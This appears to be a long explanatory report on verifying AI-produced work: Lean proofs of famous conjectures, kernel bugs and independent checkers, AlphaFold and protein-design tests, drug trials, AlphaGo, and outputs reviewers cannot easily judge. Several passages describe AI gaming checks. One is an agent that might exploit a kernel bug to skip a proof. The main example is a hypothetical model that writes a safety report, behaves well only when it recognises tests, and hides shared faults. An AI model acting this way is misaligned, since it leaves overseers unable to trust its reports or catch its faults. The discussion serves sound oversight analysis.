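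If the function returned the pair in its original order, the types would not match and the kernel would reject it. A proof of a serious theorem contains an enormous number of such steps, and almost nobody writes them out. Instead, people write short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and other parts of Lean expand these into terms. If a mistake by the person or the software produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it.

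A term can also use *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms let a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an element from any non-empty collection, and merge objects that count as equivalent. Someone could cheat by adding the theorem itself as a fourth axiom, or by leaving a gap marked with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Both show up when a user asks Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on.

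People therefore have to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, but not the proof. Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the whole proof, exported as data, takes up 61.6 gigabytes. The statements it proves, together with everything in Mathlib they rest on, take up about 0.35 gigabytes, or 1/175 as much, and people had already vetted Mathlib before the proof existed.

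### Four questions about the Riemann proof

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the 17 million lines, and no comments. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but he chose not to publish it. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, far more than the 60,000 that Landymore reported.

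Eight days earlier, Buzzard had posted *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena, setting out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The volunteers who checked Alpöge's files worked through all four.

A formal statement may not match the informal one it is meant to express. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. Slips that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If a library defined the zeta function as the constant 1, the function would have no zeros, and the "Riemann hypothesis" would follow in a line or two.

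Even reading the statement of a theorem can take a lot of work. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. He also examined the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw a Lean file attached to a paper could easily have assumed that it did.

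The Riemann proof is easier to trust because neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement it proves. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described Mathlib's version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before anyone had a proof. As a further check, Maier mentions that people combined the proof with existing Lean work to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis. A badly flawed definition would probably have blocked that derivation.

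One check is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends compiling such code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files. Sutherland compiled all of Alpöge's files without errors on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had reported to the Lean and Mathlib communities that they had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof.

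Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine a term unnoticed, so that the final theorem looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement with its proof left blank. Two independently written programs, Comparator and a component of the checker con-leche, compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proves. Both found an exact match.

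A machine-checked proof can be wrong if it exploits a bug in the checker's kernel, as happened recently. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. Paulson (2026) reports in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that both Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the proof, but that it was wrong and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

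### Who checks the checker

Lean's developers had long relied on independent checkers, hoping that a bug in one would not occur in another. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this worked well for years, until AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked.

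Paulson doubts that independent checkers add much. He knows of no case in which one caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted, and he compares using one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. The Collatz episode supports his view. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules can make the same mistakes, in which case a second checker adds little protection.

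Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both under his supervision. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one.

Two gaps remain. The first is that the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the argument is partly circular. This would matter only if a bug let a false proof about con-leche through the official kernel, and con-leche were also wrong in just the way that would let a later false proof through. The second is that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program may have bugs. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved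 that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean and Rust have different compilers, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both have the same bug.

These precautions were only weeks old when Alpöge released his proof. Sutherland recorded the following results that day:

| Program | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | All 175,187 files, one at a time | No rejections |
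| lean4lean | All 175,187 files, one at a time | Accepted all, five of them only after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |
| nanoda | The whole exported proof | Accepted after 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | The whole exported proof, with 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |

The version of con-leche bundled with Lean could not check the proof because it did not support one type of definition in it, so Sutherland used a newer version. The export was also a precaution because it is inert data, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere with the programs that checked it. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

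Con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted the proof by the next day. According to Maier, a run of the official kernel over the whole export and the last stage of Comparator, which Buzzard was waiting for, had still not finished on the morning of 22 November. Both were slow jobs that repeated work faster programs had already completed. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) listed only two things the proof still lacked: a definitive explanation for mathematicians and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem.

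### A correct proof that nobody can explain

Alpöge cannot yet explain his own Riemann proof from beginning to end. According to Maier, Alpöge admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

People do know roughly where the proof comes from. Mathematicians had already used Stepanov's method to prove a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, for curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials that vanish to high order, meaning they are extremely flat where they reach zero. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Knowing this is not enough to follow 819,000 theorems and lemmas, though Alpöge expects people will be able to simplify the argument massively.

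The other proofs in Tao's ranking are easier to understand, partly because experts had expected them. The proof about fluids with friction follows one of the expected routes. It uses a computer to build an approximate solution and then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. A specialist who hasn't read the details can still see why such a proof might work. Tao's first impression of the Riemann proof was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and symmetry. He added that mathematicians can at least ask a human author about it.

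An AI can also find a proof that people had failed to find but can quickly understand. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture limits the advantage that quantum computers can have over ordinary ones on most random inputs. In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. Like the Riemann proof, it has a certificate from Lean. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through this one and understood it. People's failure to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that they will not understand it. The proof's length and the unfamiliarity of its ideas probably affect understanding more.

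### When the written proof is a different proof

As the Navier–Stokes case showed, checking a Lean proof does not check the prose released with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a short example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with an incorrect proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. A user who checked only that Lean accepted the proof would have concluded that the original argument was correct.

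The cause is how people set up the task. They give the AI a correct formal statement and a written argument, and the AI revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. This process does not reward the AI for preserving the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding another.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the accompanying Lean code and describe two mismatches in detail. In one, the paper bounds the solution of an equation using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean theorems need five. In the other, the paper and the code use different arguments to reach different bounds on an effect of the fluid's pressure. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review, not that it is wrong.

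They doubt that AI can reliably close this gap. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't help, because someone must then show that the new translation is faithful and that it matches the original. They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than deciding whether programs halt. That argument, like the conjecture that P ≠ NP, concerns the worst cases, so many papers may still be easy to translate. The practical difficulty is more pressing, since they describe their own comparison as delicate and very time-consuming and got through only a few passages.

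The mismatch matters most to a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate estimate. She has to know which version Lean checked, because the version in the paper may be stronger. Torres notes that the Riemann proof doesn't have this problem because it has no written version.

### What human referees missed

For most of history, the only check on a proof was other mathematicians reading it. The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard that can be. Groups describe symmetry, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all the finite ones. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Over 24 days, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which formalised the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check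 proofs.

Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that mathematicians announced the proof was complete in 1983, but that it had a gap, which took another 1,221 pages to fill, in 2004. It also reports that Axiom's system found 34 major logical discrepancies in the published arguments. The most serious was in Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification relies. Walter's proof needed a certain class of groups to be closed under the operations it used, but a group called PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom's team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap in Walter's proof.

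The faulty argument had been in print for forty years, but Cook (2026) observes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself was true. Mistakes by experts may typically be like this, because experts often know why a theorem ought to hold and can repair a slip when someone finds it. AI-written papers may not deserve the same trust, since there may be nobody who knows why their theorems ought to hold. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

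Authors can be unsure of their own work, too. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, finished a proof so convoluted that he thought he might have missed something. He asked Buzzard whether it could be put into Lean.

People still need to read part of the formalised classification. Buzzard points out that the formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, scattered through a library of AI-generated code. Many of them define the "sporadic" groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern, and he has met nobody who claims to have checked these carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the list leaves nothing out, because if a group were missing, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. It is weaker evidence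 that the list contains nothing extra. If a definition also covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem "every finite simple group is on this list" would still be true, but less informative. Someone has to read the definitions to rule that out, but reading 5,600 lines of code is far less work than reading 15,000 pages of proofs.

### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody can read long before AI wrote any. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand map configurations, which a computer then checked. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result meant changing the concept of proof. Mathematicians had always been able to *survey* a proof, that is, read it through and see for themselves that it works, but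 nobody could survey the computer's part. Belief in the theorem therefore depended on evidence that the machine was reliable, and Tymoczko concluded that people knew the theorem partly by experiment.

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who come to trust a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs the others can follow. Later he announces results too complicated for them to check, and they start to write "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was much the same kind of move, although people had better grounds for trusting computers.

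Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out that something is a proof, not part of what makes it one, so a new way of finding out does not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that ordinary proofs also depend on experience. For example, someone who does a long calculation on paper has to trust that she copied every digit correctly.

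The classification strengthens their reply. According to Huxiu, no one person had read the whole proof, yet mathematicians had treated the classification as known for decades. If knowing a theorem required surveying its proof oneself, nobody would have known the classification either. Mathematicians relied on one another's work, and the 1986 error shows that this was riskier than relying on Lean.

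The mathematician Benjamin Friedman nevertheless raises Tymoczko's worry again in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts. He believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he does not know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. That standard is reasonable for people who want to understand for themselves why a theorem is true, but it is too strict a test of whether a theorem is established, since even most specialists would then know only a small part of mathematics.

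The comparison with Simon also fails for the Riemann proof. The Martians have to take Simon's word because he both finds the results and vouches for them. Claude found much of the Riemann proof, but other people checked the proof with programs they could inspect, so nobody had to trust Claude. If running one of these programs counts as an experiment, it is an unusually easy one to repeat. Sutherland posted the exported proof with instructions for checking it, and the fastest method uses about 50 gigabytes of memory and takes less than four minutes on 64 threads.

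## Designs and predictions confirmed by experiment

People have to measure something to find out whether a protein folds into a certain shape or a drug slows a disease, because formal proof cannot show either. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory. Galle found Neptune on the night the letter arrived, within one degree of the predicted position. He could test the prediction with a telescope, without checking Le Verrier's months of calculations.

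People can judge an AI's output in the same way if it implies a result that someone can measure without relying on the AI. The measurement tests only that result. Galle confirmed Neptune's position, but the orbit Le Verrier had calculated for it was much too large. In 1859 Le Verrier used similar reasoning to predict a planet inside the orbit of Mercury, and no such planet exists.

### CASP and AlphaFold

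Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to predict shapes from the sequence of amino acids alone. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

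The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences and submit their predictions before a deadline. Independent assessors, who do not know which team made each prediction, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Because the structures are secret, no team can look them up or train a model on them.

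The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. The score is the average of the four percentages. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. If every amino acid were 3 Å out of place, the prediction would score 50.

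In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures, AlphaFold 2, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. On the hardest proteins, which resembled no known structure, AlphaFold 2 had a median of 87, compared with just under 60 for the first AlphaFold, which won in 2018.

Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, also tested AlphaFold on a protein whose structure his laboratory had tried and failed for ten years to work out from X-ray data. With AlphaFold's prediction, his team solved the structure in half an hour.

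Lupas could check the prediction so quickly because he already had the data. When X-rays pass through a protein crystal, detectors record the brightness of the scattered rays but not their phase, which is how the waves line up with one another. Researchers need the phases to reconstruct the structure. If they have a model close to the true structure, they can calculate approximate phases from it and see whether the resulting structure explains the measurements. Finding such a model was the hard part. *AlphaFold two years on* lists cases in which AlphaFold's predictions worked for this purpose after every model based on known structures had failed.

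### How accurate the confident predictions are

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score out of 100. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared 102 predictions with experimental maps showing where the electrons are in a protein crystal. The researchers made the maps without using the published structures but started from AlphaFold's predictions, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

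| What they compared | Median error | Share with an error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Predictions with confidence of 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Predictions with confidence of 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Predictions with confidence below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experimental structures of the same protein, from different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

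Errors grow steadily as confidence falls, so the confidence scores are informative. Even among the most confident predictions, one amino acid in ten was more than 2 Å out of place. Some of these errors may reflect real flexibility in the proteins, because the positions measured in two experiments on the same protein also differ by that much for 5% of amino acids.

The GDT score uses the position of only one atom in each amino acid, on the protein's backbone. It doesn't measure the amino acid's side chain, which sticks out from the backbone and is often where a drug attaches. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 70, Terwilliger and colleagues found that 20% of side chains differed from the published structure, and that the experimental data clearly ruled out 7%. When they compared pairs of experimental structures, the figure was 2%. They also checked 733 amino acids that the original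 researchers had mentioned in their papers, usually because those amino acids matter to how the protein works. The data ruled out AlphaFold's side chains for 53 of them, also 7%, so the predictions were no more reliable for these amino acids than overall.

Whether such errors matter depends on what people want the structure for. An error of 1 Å makes little difference to a biologist comparing distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist fitting a drug into a pocket on the protein's surface. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming the details by experiment. In *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) also argue that structural biologists still need experiments.

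Nobody could test all the predictions that now exist. AlphaFold's public database held about 200 million in 2023. In May 2026 Biohub, an institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released an atlas of 1.1 billion, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). Laboratories have published roughly 250,000 experimental structures, about one for every 4,400 predictions in the atlas. People judge the rest by how well similar predictions did when tested. This is reasonable for confident predictions about ordinary proteins but riskier for unusual ones. AlphaFold assigns very high confidence to only 36% of the amino acids in human proteins, compared with 86% of those in the 2023 comparison.

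The best structure predictors are still specialised systems. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test in which models predicted whole structures from sequences. ESMFold2, a specialised model, averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while OpenAI's best general-purpose model averaged 0.38. OpenAI noted that some of its benchmark results might partly reflect memorisation because the structures were public. CASP avoids this problem by keeping its answers secret.

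### Proteins designed to bind

Designing a protein allows more freedom than predicting a protein's structure, because many different proteins might do the same job, whereas a prediction has to match one particular structure. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented laboratory tests of "minibinders", small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein and blocking it.

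OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model started from the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins and proposed shapes for new proteins that might fit them, using only reasoning and general-purpose code. A specialised model then chose the amino acids for each shape, and two others selected the most promising candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the new proteins and tested whether they attached to their targets. It detected binding in 35 of them, or 10.9%, including at least one for every target.

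凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out that this rate is lower than the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model from 2023. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different sets of targets. Still, it suggests that other AI systems could already produce proteins like these. People working without such systems often had to test thousands of designs to find a few that worked.

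GPT-6 models did better when they started from something that already worked. Faisal reports that when the models wrote new amino-acid sequences for known structures, 85% of the designs for one target and 62% for another attached to their target. When the models redesigned the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, 128 of 182 versions still worked.

Anthropic had published a larger test in August. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Claude chose and ran existing design tools without people making any of the design decisions. Two laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured them independently of Anthropic. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) attached to their targets, with successes against 14 of 15 targets. The laboratories dropped a sixteenth target because it clumped together and gave no usable measurement.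 These results do not show that Claude is a better designer than GPT-6.2, since the targets were different and Claude used specialised tools.

The laboratories used surface plasmon resonance, according to SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study* (2026). In this method, technicians fix one protein to a thin film of gold and let a solution containing the other flow over it. If the second protein attaches, the extra material on the surface changes how the gold reflects light. They then rinse the surface and watch how quickly this change fades, which shows how firmly the proteins bind. They don't need to know why Claude chose a particular shape, or even that an AI designed the protein.

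A protein that passes a binding test may still not work as a drug. One of OpenAI's targets was PD-L1, a protein that some tumours use to switch off immune cells. A design that attaches to the wrong side of PD-L1 would pass the test but leave the tumour's defence intact. According to Faisal, OpenAI has not published data on how tightly its proteins bind, how potent they are or whether they are toxic. Tamarind Bio's *How validated are de novo binders really?* says that many tight binders never become drug candidates because cells cannot produce them, they provoke the immune system, or they do not do what their designers intended.

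### Reading a hit rate

A laboratory that can test many designs can find a working one even if only 11% succeed. If each design has an 89% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that 20 designs all fail is 0.89²⁰, or about 10%. Testing 20 designs therefore gives the laboratory about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works.

The calculation assumes that all targets are equally hard, which was far from true in OpenAI's test. The table below uses Faisal's figures for each target and assumes that Onava tested the same number of designs, about 64, against each.

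| Target | Designs that attached | Approximate success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% | over 99% |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% | 93% |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | 80% |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | 61% |
| TrkA | 1 | 2% | 27% |

A laboratory working on TrkA would need about 150 designs, not 20, for a 90% chance of success. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single successful design.

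Binding tests also make mistakes. Suppose that 11% of designs attach, and that a test detects 90% of those but wrongly passes 5% of the others. These error rates are illustrative. Out of 1,000 designs, 110 attach and the test detects 99 of them. It also passes about 44 of the 890 that do not attach. About 69% of the positive results (99 of 143) are therefore correct. If only 1% of designs attached, only about 15% would be correct, so a test that works well on easy targets can be misleading on hard ones, where few designs attach.

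The 11% in OpenAI's report is the share of designs that tested positive, which may differ from the share that actually attach. With the error rates above, a true rate of about 7% would produce an 11% positive rate, and about 15 of the 35 positives would be false.

Retesting the positives helps a great deal if the errors are random. In the first example, a second test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct positives from 69% to about 98%. But retesting does not correct errors with a lasting cause. Some proteins stick to almost anything, so they would pass the same test every time. Laboratories can catch them by checking whether they also attach to unrelated proteins. This check matters even more with an adversarial producer, which could deliberately choose sticky proteins because they pass.

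### From days to years

How long an experiment takes depends on what people want to know. Laboratories can now measure binding for thousands of designs in about three days. Finding out whether a drug helps patients takes years and usually means testing one drug at a time.

Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. On 9 September, the company announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before applying for approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

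金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 hospitals in China and treat each for 52 weeks. Patients receive either the drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The main measurement is how quickly patients lose lung capacity, which the researchers check by having them breathe out as hard as they can.

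The placebo group is necessary because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have done without the drug. Patients with this disease decline at very different speeds, so one who stays stable for a year may have been lucky. With enough patients assigned at random, the two groups should decline at about the same rate if the drug does nothing.

Even this trial will leave some questions open. Lung capacity is easier to measure than survival, but patients care about both. The trial may also miss rare side effects. If half the patients receive the drug and it seriously harms one person in a thousand, there is an 85% chance that the trial will include no cases of that harm.

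To keep costs down, drug developers start with cheap tests. They discard most designs on a computer and test the rest in the laboratory, and only a few drugs reach patients. Before the current trial, Insilico tested rentosertib on 71 patients for 12 weeks. On average, lung capacity rose slightly in patients taking the highest dose and fell in those taking the placebo. This was encouraging enough to justify a larger trial but too little evidence for approval.

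The earliest tests, which are run on computers, are the least reliable. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* acknowledges that such tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. Some of the company's own results from November have this limitation. On a benchmark for building proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of designs by its best internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but 凤凰网 notes that these figures come from computer tests and have not yet been confirmed in the laboratory.

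Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics partly because biology requires laboratory work. Mathematicians can check a formal proof in minutes, but it takes a year to see whether a drug has worked in a patient's lungs.

### Move 37

In games, people can judge an AI's choices by who wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play at that stage. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. One of the English-language commentators thought it was a mistake. The other, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, could not tell whether it was good or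 bad, but AlphaGo went on to win the game.

AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that move 37 was brilliant, though people often cite it as proof. Suppose AlphaGo would have won 85% of the time if the move was excellent and 80% if it was ordinary. Someone who thought these equally likely before the game should be only about 51.5% sure after the win that the move was excellent. To detect such a small difference by the usual statistical standards, researchers would have to play out the game from move 37 and from a more conventional move, about 900 times after each. They could have a program play against itself, but the results would only show how good the move is in games between programs.

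AlphaGo's strange moves were not always good. In the fourth game, Lee played a brilliant move, and AlphaGo replied with a series of moves that also puzzled the commentators. These were blunders, and AlphaGo lost the game. It still won the match four games to one, which is good evidence that it was the stronger player but doesn't show which of its moves helped it win.

### When experiments can settle the matter

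People can judge an output by experiment only if they can measure what they care about, or something closely tied to it. A protein's binding is easy to measure, but it is only loosely tied to whether the protein will cure anyone. A drug's effect on lung capacity is a better guide to whether the drug is worth taking, but it takes far longer to measure.

The results also have to arrive in time to affect the decision. Manufacturers choose the strains for a winter flu vaccine about six months ahead, because production takes that long. If an AI recommends different strains, manufacturers can't check how well they match the flu in circulation until that winter, after the vaccine has been made. They can still use the result to decide how much to trust the AI the following year.

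Experiments can separate good outputs from lucky ones only if they can be repeated enough times. OpenAI could pay for 322 tests, and a Go program can play thousands of games in a short time. A company can merge with its largest competitor only once, so if profits rise afterwards, its directors will not know whether the merger was the reason.

Failures must also be survivable. In OpenAI's test, 287 designs showed no sign of binding, and the only loss was the cost of making and testing them. A laboratory can therefore accept a failure rate of 89%, but an engineer building bridges cannot. For some designs, the only complete test is to use them for real. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine that spreads by itself among wild animals, to stop a disease before it reaches people. Researchers could study it in caged animals and perhaps on a remote island, but these trials would not show how it might evolve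 in millions of animals over many years. If it proved harmful after release, nobody could recall it.

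## Outputs people cannot reliably judge, and how far help extends their judgement

When people can neither demand a formal proof nor wait for an experiment, they have to judge the output by reading it. Editors judge articles and boards judge business plans this way, and it works reasonably well for familiar kinds of work. It works badly when the output has certain features, and an AI system can produce outputs that have all of them at once.

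### What defeats a careful reader

Many outputs come without a certificate, such as a formal proof, that would let people check them. Along with his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge published a short note describing the argument in words. One expert told Konstantin Kakaes, who writes Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that the note read like the work of an insane person and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." A legal opinion or a plan for tax reform may be just as strange but has no Lean code to verify it. Readers then judge it by whether the author sounds sensible, which is a poor guide to work beyond their knowledge.

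The effects of an output may also appear late or be mixed with the effects of other causes, as with the national strategy. If a central bank follows an AI's advice on interest rates and inflation falls two years later, a drop in the oil price may have caused the fall.

Sometimes people don't agree on what counts as success. Two experienced teachers may reject each other's favourite curriculum because one cares most about exam results and the other about whether children enjoy reading. Asking more teachers won't resolve this disagreement, though it would help if the teachers were making random mistakes about a question with one right answer.

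Reviewers are more likely to make a mistake when judging a longer argument. A reviewer who judges each step correctly 99% of the time has an 82% chance of judging every step correctly in a 20-step argument, but less than a 1% chance in a 500-step argument.

An adversarial producer is more likely to mislead a reviewer than a careless one, and a producer can be adversarial without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a model can't answer a question correctly, and each wrong answer it gives has a 1% chance of looking right to the reviewer. If the model writes 500 answers and its developers keep the one she likes best, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the 500 will look right to her.

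### A 300-page argument that a model is safe

Suppose an AI company asks its best model to investigate whether its next model is safe to release. The investigating model runs 40 experiments and writes a 300-page report concluding that the new model will not deceive or sabotage the people who use it. The board has two weeks to decide whether to believe this conclusion.

The conclusion is a claim that something does not exist, so no short certificate is available. The report instead relies on tests, including 10,000 staged conversations with no incidents. If these were a random sample of real use, the board could be 95% confident that incidents occur in fewer than 3 in 10,000 conversations. At a billion conversations a day, there could still be up to 300,000 incidents daily. But the sample isn't random, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only in tests.

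The board would not learn much about whether the new model is safe by waiting. If nothing goes wrong in the first year, the model may be safe, the company's monitoring may have stopped it from causing harm, or it may not yet have had a good enough opportunity to do so. "Safe" in the report may also mean "no more dangerous than the last model", while some board members had a stricter standard in mind.

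The board's own experts have time to repeat six of the 40 experiments. If three of the 40 are wrong in ways that matter and the experts choose at random, there is a 61% chance that they miss all three. They could choose better if they knew where to look, but the model that wrote the report is closely related to the one under review and may share its faults, including any tendency to hide them.

The experts can still check much of the report, including whether the data exist, the code runs and the statistics follow from the data. They struggle to establish that the report hasn't left out an experiment that would have changed the conclusion. Companies that plan to hand alignment research to AI systems would regularly have to make decisions like this.

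### How often people get it wrong

To measure how often people misjudge something, a researcher needs to know the right answer. Studies of human judgement therefore use questions with an answer key and give the judges less time or knowledge than the people who wrote the key had.

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, when guessing would have scored 25%. They had unrestricted access to the web and spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after Rein's team discounted questions that the experts later recognised as flawed.

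If people who don't know an answer guess at random, a score of 34% means the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers, compared with about 53% for the experts. So half an hour of searching gave clever people very little of what a specialist knows. GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions. Later models overtook the experts, so an outsider who reads their answers is now in the situation GPQA was designed to study, judging answers from a system that outperforms them. The study doesn't show how outsiders would do if a model explained its answer, and a good explanation might help a great deal.

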